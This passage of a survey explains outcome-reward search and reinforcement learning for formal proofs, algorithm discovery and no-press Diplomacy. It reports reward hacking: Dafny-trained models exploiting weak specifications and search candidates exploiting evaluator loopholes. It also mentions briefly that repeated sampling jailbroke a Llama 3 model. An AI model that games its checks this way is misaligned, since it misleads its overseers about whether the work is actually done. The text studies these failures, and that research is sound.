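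AlphaProof had solved 50 of 100 research conjectures with known solutions. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model with downloadable weights, also solved 50 in the h1 loop, for less than an estimated $0.30 per problem, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78. The newer models' pretraining data may have included some of the solutions in ordinary mathematical prose. But GPT-5.6 Sol also settled eight of 236 problems that were still open, which prior exposure to solutions cannot explain.

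The pass@k formula assumes that every attempt starts afresh, but in these successes each round of an attempt could use Lean's response to the last one, so the chance of success could rise as the attempt went on. Accepted h1 attempts went through as many as 1,123 rounds of summarising and ran for up to 95 hours. On five open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, extending one attempt could cost less than starting several new ones. The results still depended heavily on design details. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in another simple loop, but overtook it in h1 at the same budget, because h1 made more efficient use of Lean and of stored context.

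OpenAI's October 2026 release was much larger. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports. The average result took computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The 372 groups equal about 9% of the number of problems, but this is not an ordinary pass rate, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant and included partial progress as well as solutions. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland has asked the company to publish the failed problems too, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

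Infobae reports that OpenAI's repository includes Lean proofs, which can be checked exactly, for only about 42% of the main results. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. It also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A complete Lean proof rules out sign errors that break an argument.

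On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof, which is about 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it correct the next day. They ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof.

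People could therefore confirm a major theorem within a day, before anyone had read the whole argument. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting it before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. A program can thus search for proofs that are long or hard to read, as long as the checker can process them.

Neither case shows how much outcome-based reinforcement learning on formal proofs contributed. DeepMind has published AlphaProof's training method and many of its settings, but OpenAI did not publish the prompts or its model's name. The public accounts of the Riemann proof describe how Alpöge worked and how others checked the result, and menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* points out that they contain no procedure an ordinary Claude user could repeat. Each model may have trained on Lean proofs, final answers, or both.

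The order of work on another problem suggests that Lean is sometimes used only as a final check. For its September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop a solution and then 17 hours to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. In AlphaProof, by contrast, Lean checks every step of the search. If a model first works out an argument in ordinary language, Lean can confirm the result, but it doesn't make the ideas behind it easier to find. General models had already done well by reasoning in ordinary language. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* attributes the company's gold-medal score of 35 points at the 2025 IMO to a general-purpose reasoning model.

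### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean certifies that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but the person or program that wrote the statement may have meant something else. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the statement omits "greater than 2", it is false because 2 is a counterexample. Adding a contradictory condition, such as that the number is also odd, makes it trivially true because no such number exists. In both cases, a program can earn full reward in one or two steps without making progress on the conjecture.

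Statements that are accidentally false are fairly easy to notice, because a short disproof of a famous conjecture makes people suspicious. Moalla and colleagues found several such statements in a public collection of formal conjectures when their system disproved them. For example, the formal version of the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem about three-dimensional shapes, was missing a hypothesis. The maintainers have since corrected most of the errors. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because its proof looks like the success people hoped for.

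If mistakes in some training problems make them easy to solve, a model can learn to look for such mistakes. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language in which a checker proves that code meets a formal specification. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but part of the gain came from exploiting weak specifications. For example, if the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list passes.

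After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model revise its code over several turns, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. This gain is not directly comparable to the earlier one, because both the tasks and the training method changed, but it is better evidence that the models learned to write correct programs.

AlphaProof's training was less exposed to this problem because its purpose was to learn how to prove things, and a valid proof of a mistranslated statement still serves that purpose. At the Olympiad, where the meaning of each statement mattered, people translated the statements.

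The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to check than the proof, since Mathlib already contained a formal definition of the hypothesis. *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that reviewers used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Sutherland's checks also found that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no additional unproved assumptions.

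Most results don't have a well-known formal statement, and writing one can be a research project in itself. Tan cites the Liquid Tensor Experiment, an effort to formalise a theorem by Peter Scholze, in which a team of experts needed a month just to state the key intermediate theorem in Lean.

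## Searching for algorithms and counterexamples by score

An engineer looking for a faster program or a mathematician looking for a counterexample wants one excellent answer and doesn't care how many bad ones come before it. In many such problems, a computer can score each candidate, such as by timing a program or adding up the sizes of the circles packed into a square. This score is an outcome reward because it depends only on the finished candidate. Unlike a proof checker's verdict, it can rank one failed candidate above another.

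### Repeated sampling

The simplest search is best-of-N sampling. On a single problem with pass rate p, its chance of failure shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Progress across a whole set of problems is much slower. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) fitted a growth law to it, which can be written as

−log(share of problems solved with k attempts) ≈ a·k^(−b)

where a and b depend on the model and the problems. Suppose b is 0.3 and a single attempt at each problem solves half of them. Ten attempts then solve 71%, a hundred solve 84% and a thousand solve 92%.

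In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) attributed the difference to the few problems with tiny pass rates. If pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of failure after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so 99 attempts leave 1% of the problems unsolved. If every problem had a pass rate of 50%, 99 attempts would leave fewer than one in 10^29 unsolved. They proved that the power law holds with exponent b when the density of pass rates near zero behaves like p^(b−1) and, under mild assumptions, only then. Without such a tail of hard problems, success rises faster. This happened when researchers tried to trick one Llama 3 model into answering harmful requests, because every request worked within the allowed number of attempts.

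The 2024 measurements used models that are now weak. Newer measurements test agents on longer tasks. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports three attempts by Qwen3.8-Max at each of about 3,000 tasks. About 16% of the attempts succeeded, and the model solved 27.9% of the tasks at least once. It solved no tasks in 20 of the 46 task families.

Extra attempts help only if a checker can recognise the successes. Suppose a model answers correctly 0.1% of the time, and its checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. Only about 9% of the accepted answers are right, and drawing more samples doesn't change that proportion. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) also notes that a checker's errors limit the gains from resampling.

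*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested two models on coding and tool-use tasks. The share of tasks with at least one success kept rising up to 16 attempts, but majority voting, the models' own judgements and GPT-5 as an outside judge all failed to pick out the successes reliably. In *PANINI-DR* (2026), one run of a research agent answered 61.3% of 150 questions correctly. At least one of eight runs was correct on 70.0% of the questions, but a vote among the runs was correct on only 64.7%.

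### AlphaTensor: trillions of moves per turn

Computers constantly multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. The textbook method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices uses eight multiplications, but in 1969 Strassen found one that uses seven. Applying his method twice multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications.

In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search for these algorithms into a single-player game. The game starts from a tensor, a three-dimensional table that describes the multiplication task. On each move, the player chooses three lists of numbers that define a simple tensor and subtracts that tensor from the table. When only zeros remain, the moves form a correct algorithm that uses one multiplication per move.

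For 4×4 matrices, the three lists have 48 entries in total. If each entry is 0 or 1, there are 2^48, or about 280 trillion, possible moves. If each entry is a whole number from −2 to 2, there are about 10^33. By comparison, chess and Go offer hundreds of moves per turn.

Each move subtracts one point, so the score of a completed game depends only on its length, with no credit for particular moves. A game that reaches the move limit gets a further penalty based on an upper bound on how many moves would clear what is left, so failed games also get graded scores.

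DeepMind's program, AlphaTensor, is built on AlphaZero and, like AlphaProof, combines a network that samples promising moves with a tree search. Two properties of the problem made successes more common:

- Splitting a tensor into simple parts is hard, but adding simple parts together is easy. Fawzi and colleagues generated 5 million random sets of parts, added each set up and trained the network to recover the parts. Combining this with practice on the real targets worked much better than either alone, even though random tensors have different properties from the real ones.
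- The same multiplication task has many equivalent descriptions in different coordinate systems, and a solution in one converts easily into a solution in the original. AlphaTensor played in about 100,000 of them at once and needed to succeed in only one.

AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications instead of 49, though it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, it reduced the multiplications needed for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76. It also found more than 14,000 essentially different ways to multiply 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications. Only one had been known, so successes were more plentiful than they had seemed. Training took a week, with 1,600 processes playing games in parallel.

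### AlphaEvolve: editing programs and keeping the best

AlphaTensor's game suits only problems of one mathematical form. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe, works on any problem where a program can score the candidates. The user supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It draws a program to improve, along with several other good ones, from a database.
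2. A language model reads these programs and their scores and writes an edit.
3. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it. Easy tests can come first, so that weak candidates drop out before the expensive ones.
4. The new program goes into the database with its score. The database favours high scores but also preserves variety, so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early.

The language model's parameters never change. The search improves because the model starts from better programs each time, and its knowledge of code lets it avoid most useless edits. Thousands of samples are enough, whereas the earlier system FunSearch used millions.

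For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve writes a program that searches for answers within a time limit, rather than writing the answer directly. The program's score is that of the best object it finds. One slow call to a language model can then start a search through millions of candidates that uses little compute.

AlphaEvolve improved the best known results for 14 sizes of matrix multiplication. For 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, it found a method that uses 48 multiplications. AlphaTensor's method uses 47 but doesn't work for ordinary numbers. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. Many of the constructions it matched were probably already optimal.

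Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, extended the tests of AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). On one inequality, AlphaEvolve beat the published bound using only a few dollars' worth of a cheap language model. Advice from experts made a large difference. On one problem about finding small sets of points, AlphaEvolve did poorly until the researchers told it what size was possible. It then quickly found much smaller sets and eventually reached that size.

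Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve worked for many months to discover the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions. A good score often takes repeated attempts, even if the first version is quick to write.

Google Cloud made AlphaEvolve generally available in 2026. *CodeEvolve* (2025), one of the open versions, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

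### Training the model during the search

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, train a language model on the problem it is trying to solve. Their method, TTT-Discover, runs for 50 rounds. In each round, it picks eight starting points from the solutions found so far, has the model make 64 attempts to improve on each, scores the results and updates an adapter on the model. The 25,600 attempts cost about $500 per problem with the open model gpt-oss-120b.

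Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, which is the wrong goal when only the best answer counts. Training can even make the best answer rarer while the average rises, as in the case that Huang and colleagues constructed. TTT-Discover maximises a different quantity:

J = log E[e^(βR)]

Here R is the reward, E is the average over attempts and β controls how strongly training favors the best attempts. Suppose that 63 attempts in a group get a reward of 1 and one gets a reward of 2. If each attempt were weighted by its reward, the best would get 3% of the total weight. With β = 2 it gets about 10%, and with β = 5 about 70%. A high β makes training unstable early on, and a low one leaves too little signal later, when improvements are small, so TTT-Discover adjusts β during training.

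Yuksekgonul and colleagues used a competition to write the fastest *kernel*, a small program for a graphics chip, to separate the effects of search and training. Every version of their method made the same number of attempts.

| Attempts start from | Training | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Scratch | None | 5,352 |
| Scratch | For average reward | 5,329 |
| Scratch | For the best reward | 5,274 |
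| Earlier solutions | None | 2,061 |
| Earlier solutions | For average reward | 1,986 |
| Earlier solutions | For the best reward | 1,203 |

The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds. Building on earlier solutions accounts for most of the improvement and needs no training. Training for the best reward cut the time by a further 42%, enough to beat the human entry, but it barely improved attempts that started from scratch. The table covers one task, with apparently one run per row, and the researchers acknowledge that further tuning might have helped the weaker versions.

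Results on other problems are less dramatic. One problem, posed by Paul Erdős in 1955, asks how evenly the differences between two halves of a set of whole numbers can be spread. Results are scored by a bound on the unevenness, and smaller is better. TTT-Discover reached 0.380876, compared with 0.380906 for independent sampling from the same model and 0.380924 for AlphaEvolve, which used different models. On a related inequality, AlphaEvolve's result remained better. In a second kernel competition, TTT-Discover did not significantly beat the best human entry. An open copy of AlphaEvolve did worse than TTT-Discover on the tasks where both ran, but a length limit cut off many of the copy's responses, so the comparison is unfair to the copy.

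Training on the score can also narrow the search. *CURIO* (2026) adds a reward for curiosity. On two of the same mathematical problems, its candidate programs were more varied than TTT-Discover's throughout training.

TTT-Discover works only with graded rewards. As with GRPO, the reward produces no update if every attempt scores 0. For problems with a right-or-wrong check, AlphaProof instead trained on easier variants.

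### The Jacobian counterexample

A polynomial map takes several numbers and returns several numbers, each given by a polynomial. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map sends points that are close enough together to different places. According to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, such a map of the complex numbers sends all points to different places, and another polynomial map can undo it.

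On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions. He did so in a casual post on X, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts. The map sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check the collision by hand and the determinant with a short calculation. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also verifies the map in Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean. The two-dimensional case remains open.

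Tao concluded in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map. The polynomials have degree up to seven, so the determinant could have degree 18, and all its non-constant terms must vanish. Tao counts 1,299 equations, though his formula gives 1,329, and compares them with the 120 adjustable coefficients in a polynomial of degree seven. The map has three such polynomials, so there are 360 coefficients, still far fewer than the equations.

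Knowing what the answer looks like would not have helped a brute-force search much. Written out in full, the map has only 16 nonzero coefficients, all integers from -12 to 12, but more than 10^49 maps of the same degree fit that description.

The right idea can make the search space very small. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors, so it can be written in three ways as a linear polynomial times a quadratic one. Multiplication therefore sends three different pairs to the same product, but a suitable condition ensures that nearby pairs have different products. The remaining task is to cut this map down to three dimensions in a way that leaves ordinary three-dimensional space. Up to symmetry, Tao had only three kinds of cut to consider, and one of them works.

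Mathematicians worked out this explanation after they had the map. In the announcement, Alpöge credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the map. Those credits don't show how much of the work was search and how much was reasoning about structure.

A graded score for this problem, such as the number of unwanted terms of the determinant that have vanished, would be easy to write but a poor guide. The map that leaves every point in place already has a perfect score, because its determinant is always 1, but it is not a counterexample. A search that maximized this score would be likely to settle on maps of that kind.

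### When a graded score helps and when it misleads

A graded score helps when a better-scoring candidate is also a better starting point, which is why the counting lock is so much easier to open than the silent one. Georgiev and colleagues saw this in a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another. A score based on the distances between the cylinders made the search faster and more successful, because a count of touching cylinders doesn't change when a gap shrinks from a centimetre to a millimetre. They also found that AlphaEvolve sometimes did poorly on problems without a smooth score.

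A second measure can refine a coarse score. The number of multiplications in a matrix algorithm is a whole number and seldom improves, so Novikov and colleagues also scored how often a search program reached its best number from different random starts. If two programs both reach 49 multiplications, the one that does so more often scores higher and may be the better one to edit next.

Candidates can sometimes raise their score without getting closer to what people want. The search can drift toward trivial solutions that score fairly well and that it has trouble moving away from. The score can also leave out part of the aim. The competition's organisers noted that TTT-Discover's fast kernel stores some numbers at lower precision, which the rules allowed but which could cause numerical errors in full-scale use. TTT-Discover also improved scores on a benchmark for removing noise from genetic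 data, but Eric Sun, a biologist who reviewed the result, cautioned that such gains may not lead to new biological insight. Candidates may also exploit outright loopholes in the evaluator.

More search can itself make an imperfect score worse, as Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, showed for problems with right and wrong answers. Suppose a learned model scores the answers, and the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve. Right answers have the higher mean μ_c, but wrong answers have the larger spread σ_w. With a few attempts, choosing the top score helps. With many, the top score increasingly belongs to a wrong answer from the far end of the wider curve. The turning point is roughly

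n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ_w is the mean for wrong answers and σ_c the spread for right ones. If the means differ by 1 and σ_c is 1, the turning point is about 23 attempts for σ_w = 1.4 and about 270,000 for σ_w = 1.2. The formula is only a rough guide, partly because it ignores how rare right answers are. If right answers have the larger spread, extra attempts continue to help in the long run, but failures decline roughly as a power of the number of attempts instead of exponentially.

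Yano and colleagues propose fitting two bell curves to the scores during sampling and stopping near the estimated turning point. The method needs no labeled answers, but it assumes that the curve with the higher mean represents the correct answers.

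## Diplomacy: more than 10^20 orders per turn

AlphaTensor chooses among trillions of moves, but each move always has the same effect. In the board game Diplomacy, a move's effect depends on what six other players choose at the same time.

Each player controls a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. Players start with three or four armies and fleets and can build more by capturing centres. Each turn, players write one order for each of their units, then reveal all orders at once. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, support another unit, or take part in carrying an army across water. In the full game, players negotiate before each turn. Most of the research described here uses the *no-press* version, in which players can communicate only through their orders.

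Many games end in a draw. A common rule then divides the victory among the players in proportion to the square of the number of centres each holds. Three survivors with 16, 12 and 6 centres would get 59%, 33% and 8%. Seven equally good players each average one seventh, or 14.3%.

A unit has about 26 legal orders on average. A player with three units can therefore choose from about 17,600 combinations of orders. A player with 17 units, the most possible before winning, can choose from about 10^24. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles et al., 2020) estimates that all players together have between 10^21 and 10^64 combinations per turn.

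Most of these combinations are useless, because many orders work only when paired with a specific other order. Suppose France orders its army in Paris to move to Burgundy, and Germany orders its army in Munich to move there too. The two are equally strong, so neither gets in. If France's army in Marseille supports the move from Paris, France has two units against one and takes Burgundy. Support for any other move would have done nothing. Italy can cancel the support by attacking Marseille on the same turn.

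In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) give an example from a two-player version, France against Austria. Their program, playing France, had an army in Tyrolia, next to Austria's supply centres. Austria's six units had 17, 6, 8, 18, 18 and 16 legal orders, or about 4.2 million combinations. Exactly two combinations would destroy the French army, and the researchers put the chance of randomly drawing one of them at roughly one in a million. The program considered neither, so it rated France's position as strong. Human opponents quickly found the right orders.

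When a program with this blind spot learns from games against itself, neither side may ever find the winning reply to a position. The final results then make the position look better than it is, and the program learns to aim for it.

### How DORA narrows the choice

Bakhtin and colleagues, who worked at Facebook, built a program called DORA to deal with this problem. It learned entirely by playing against itself, without human games or rewards for intermediate achievements. On each turn, it goes through these steps:

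1. A *proposal network* samples 250 complete sets of orders for each player, and the program keeps the 50 most likely.
2. In the two-player game, this gives 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of order sets. The program uses the rules to work out the position that each pair leads to, and a *value network* estimates each player's final score from there.
3. From this table of 2,500 estimates, the program computes an approximate *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own.
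4. The program looks for better order sets by making small changes to those in the equilibrium. If it finds one that clearly improves a player's score, it adds the set to the table and computes the equilibrium again.
5. The program plays according to the equilibrium, except that 10% of the time it picks a candidate at random.

An equilibrium strategy usually has to be random, because opponents can counter a predictable one. The table shows one player's gains in a small two-player zero-sum game.

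| | Opponent picks X | Opponent picks Y |
|---|---|---|
| Player picks A | −1 | +2 |
| Player picks B | +1 | −3 |

If the player always picks A, the opponent will always pick X. At equilibrium, the player picks A four times out of seven and loses an average of one seventh of a point whatever the opponent does. DORA approximates such mixtures with *regret matching*. It simulates the choice 256 times and tracks each option's regret, which is how much more the option would have earned than the mixture DORA was using. It then picks options in proportion to their regret, ignoring any that would have earned less than the mixture.

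The small changes in step 4 make the search practical. The program takes a promising set of orders, picks a random place on the map and gives new random orders to the player's units next to it. During training, it generates 1,000 of these variants and keeps the one that does best against the opponent's current strategy. If a candidate already has four of six orders right, and the other two units have 18 options each, only 324 combinations remain once the program picks the right place. AlphaEvolve relies on the same idea when it edits good programs.

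After each turn, the program trains both networks. The proposal network learns to suggest the orders that the equilibrium uses. The value network's estimate V(s) for the current position s moves toward the average value of the positions that could follow:

V(s) ← (1 − α)·V(s) + α·[ r(s) + γ·Σ σ(a)·V(f(s, a)) ]

Here a is a combination of both players' orders, σ(a) is its probability at equilibrium, and f(s, a) is the position it leads to. The reward r comes from the result of the game, α sets the size of the update, and γ sets how much later rewards count. This rule spreads information about the result backwards from the last turn to earlier ones, whereas GRPO credits every step equally.

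Besides the final score, DORA depends on learned values and an exact simulator. The learned values let it judge orders without finishing the game. The simulator lets it compare thousands of combinations of orders each turn without playing them, which is impossible when the outcome depends on how a person will respond to an offer. Even in Diplomacy, the simulator only computes the consequences of everyone's orders, so DORA predicts the other players' orders by assuming that they play as it does.

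Training also took a lot of computation. The two-player version used 192 graphics processors, 188 of them just to play games, for about a week in each of two stages.

### Two players: stronger than people, but exploitable

To test the search for new orders, Bakhtin and colleagues trained three versions of the two-player program and rated them in Elo.

| New candidates during training | Elo |
|---|---|
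| None | 927 |
| Random legal orders | 956 |
| Small changes to good orders | 1,023 |

Each rating has a standard error of 13 points, so random orders may not have helped. Small changes clearly helped, giving a lead of 96 points over the version with no new candidates, which corresponds to winning about 64% of the time against it. Changes to the network's design had a larger effect. Replacing an older design with a transformer, then enlarging it and separating the value and proposal networks, added 225 points in total.

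DORA then played 26 games against five of the best human players of the two-player version, including the one ranked first on webdiplomacy.net. The players could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, the harder side, for an average of 87%.

The researchers also calculated a luck-adjusted average of 78%. In the small game above, a player who follows the equilibrium loses one seventh of a point on average. If the player draws A when the opponent picks Y, the player gains 2 points, which is about 2.1 more than expected, and that difference is luck. The adjustment uses DORA's value estimates to subtract this kind of luck on every turn. Even the lower figure is well above 50%, and none of the five players won more games than they lost.

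A program trained specifically to beat DORA won 90.5% of its games against DORA. It started from copies of DORA's networks and continued the same kind of training, but it played against a fixed DORA and looked for the best reply instead of an equilibrium. A program trained with a simpler policy gradient method won 77%. When DORA also searched for new orders during play, the first program's win rate fell to 85.8%.

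No opponent could average more than 50% over both sides of this game against a true equilibrium strategy, so DORA is far from one. Bakhtin and colleagues prove that a simplified form of their method reaches equilibrium, but that form considers every legal action and visits every position an unlimited number of times, while DORA considers a few dozen candidates per turn. An exploiter also has an easier task than its target, because it doesn't need to balance its own choices against a clever reply. The five experts had far fewer games to look for such weaknesses. A win against the best available opponents is therefore weak evidence that a strategy is safe against an opponent who can study it at length.

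### Seven players and incompatible conventions

For the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues trained another DORA from scratch and compared it with SearchBot. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, 2020) had trained SearchBot to imitate human play from about 46,000 games, then added an equilibrium search on each turn. SearchBot scored 26.6% in anonymous games against people and ranked 17th out of 901 players on webdiplomacy.net.

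In each test below, one program played against six copies of another. "Human start" is a program that began with networks trained on human games and then learned by playing against itself.

| Lone program | Six opponents | Score of the lone program |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| Human start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Human start | 0.5% |
| DORA | Human start | 2.2% |
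| Human start | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |

An equal share would be 14.3%. A lone DORA among SearchBots gets somewhat less than that, while a lone SearchBot among DORAs gets almost nothing. Neither program is simply better, because each does badly when the other is in the majority.

The researchers attribute this to each group having its own conventions. Suppose two allies each have a unit next to an enemy province. Either ally can attack while the other supports, but if both attack, they block each other, and if both support, nothing happens. The two working arrangements are equally effective and earn the same reward, so training strengthens whichever one happens to become common first. If a group has settled ten such choices, a newcomer who guesses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching them all.

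The reward is correct here because it measures exactly what the players want, a high score. However, it measures success only against the opponents present in training. No amount of self-play can reveal which of several equally good conventions a different group uses. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the drivers' existing convention rather than one it worked out for itself.

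This problem doesn't arise in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. Such a game can have several equilibria, but a strategy from any of them guarantees a player the same average result.

The last two rows of the table are the clearest evidence for this explanation. SearchBot and DORA differ in strength as well as conventions, but the two DORAs were trained by the same method from different random starts and still did poorly when they played each other.

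### Keeping training close to human play

An obvious remedy is to start from human games, as "human start" did. That program scored 36.3% among SearchBots, which play like people, but only because the researchers stopped training after 50,000 updates and never let the proposal network used for practice games move away from human play. With more self-play, its score fell to 28.4% after 300,000 updates. A version whose proposals could change during practice scored 20.5% after 100,000 updates.

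Jacob and colleagues instead built the human conventions into what the program maximises. They first trained a network to imitate people, which gives each order set a a probability τ(a). A player with strategy π then maximises

U = u(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

where u(π) is the player's expected score against the other players' current strategies. D is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far π is from τ:

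D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / τ(a) )

λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from human play. For fixed opponents, the best strategy under this penalty gives each order set a probability proportional to τ(a)·e^(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the order set's expected score.

Suppose people choose attack A 90% of the time and attack B 10% of the time, and B's expected score is 0.05 higher. With λ = 0.1, the program chooses B about 15% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it chooses B about 94% of the time. If the two attacks have the same expected score, it keeps the human proportions for any λ above zero. A small penalty therefore keeps the program close to human habits when actions are equally good, but still lets it depart from them when another action has a higher expected score.

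GRPO has a similar penalty, but a model that drifts can still earn full reward on a mathematics problem, since a correct answer counts whatever its style. In Diplomacy, drifting can lower the score because the other players no longer respond as expected.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) puts this idea into DORA's training loop in place of the ordinary equilibrium step. While computing the equilibrium, the resulting program, Diplodocus, repeatedly draws a λ for each player from a range of values, to account for a mixture of typical human players and stronger, less conventional ones. It then chooses its own orders with a low λ, so it can play more strongly while still modelling the other players as human-like.

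The researchers organised 200 games in which one program played against six people. Players knew that each game contained a program but not which player it was. The two versions of Diplodocus differ in how closely training kept them to human play, and "High" was kept closer.

| Program | How it learned | Average score | Elo rank among 43 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play kept close to human play | 27% | 1 |
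| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker penalty | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best reply to an imitation of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 32 |

Each program played 50 games, and the standard errors are 3 or 4 points, which is too imprecise to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people or even BRBot. Diplodocus's lead over DORA is much larger. In games among programs, where the standard errors are about one point, both versions of Diplodocus scored 28% or 29%, compared with 18% for BRBot and 13% for DORA. Three expert players also judged the tournament games without knowing which program was which, and each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest.

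Diplodocus found unusual strategies even though it stayed close to human play. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, describes several in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). As Germany, traditionally a land power, Diplodocus built mainly fleets and left its border with France weakly defended. Most French players didn't attack, because they didn't see a German fleet as a threat. In another game, it abandoned all of England, later won it back, and finished in a strong position.

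Zijlstra was also playing Austria when Diplodocus, as Italy, moved into one of his home provinces. It then repeatedly supported his units where they needed no support, which he took as an offer of alliance. He began to cooperate and left his position slightly exposed, and Diplodocus launched a crippling attack. The unnecessary support could work as a signal only because human players read it that way. An agent that had learned different conventions through DORA's self-play might have sent a signal that no person would understand.

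### Starting from human games

Reinforcement learning added little to DipNet, the first neural network to play Diplomacy well. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained it on more than 150,000 human games, then continued with self-play, using a standard policy gradient without any search over orders. In tests by Anthony and colleagues, one copy of the self-play version scored 15.1% against six copies of the version trained only on human games, barely more than an equal share of 14.3%.

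Anthony and colleagues, at DeepMind, got much better results from the same kind of starting point by adding a search. Their method, *best response policy iteration*, samples a set of candidate orders c for one player and B combinations of orders b for the others. It then estimates the value of each candidate as

Q(c) = (1/B) · Σ v( T(s, c, b) )

T(s, c, b) is the position that follows from s when everyone carries out these orders, and v is the value network's estimate of the player's score from there. The program plays the candidate with the highest average, trains its networks on the resulting games, and then repeats the procedure with the improved networks.

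Like DORA, this program uses an exact simulator and learned values. But it looks for the best reply to the orders it predicts from its opponents, whereas DORA computes an equilibrium in which the opponents can adapt too. Even perfect best replies can cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so two of the three versions also trained against earlier copies of the program. The candidate orders come only from the networks, half of them from the original network that imitates people. The program will therefore probably miss good orders that these networks almost never suggest. DORA's small changes address this problem.

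The three versions scored between 19% and 26% when playing alone against six DipNets. A lone DipNet scored at most 2.3% against six copies of any version. The three versions were also exploitable, and the strongest exploiter scored 48% when playing alone against six copies of its target.

### Splitting the orders between units

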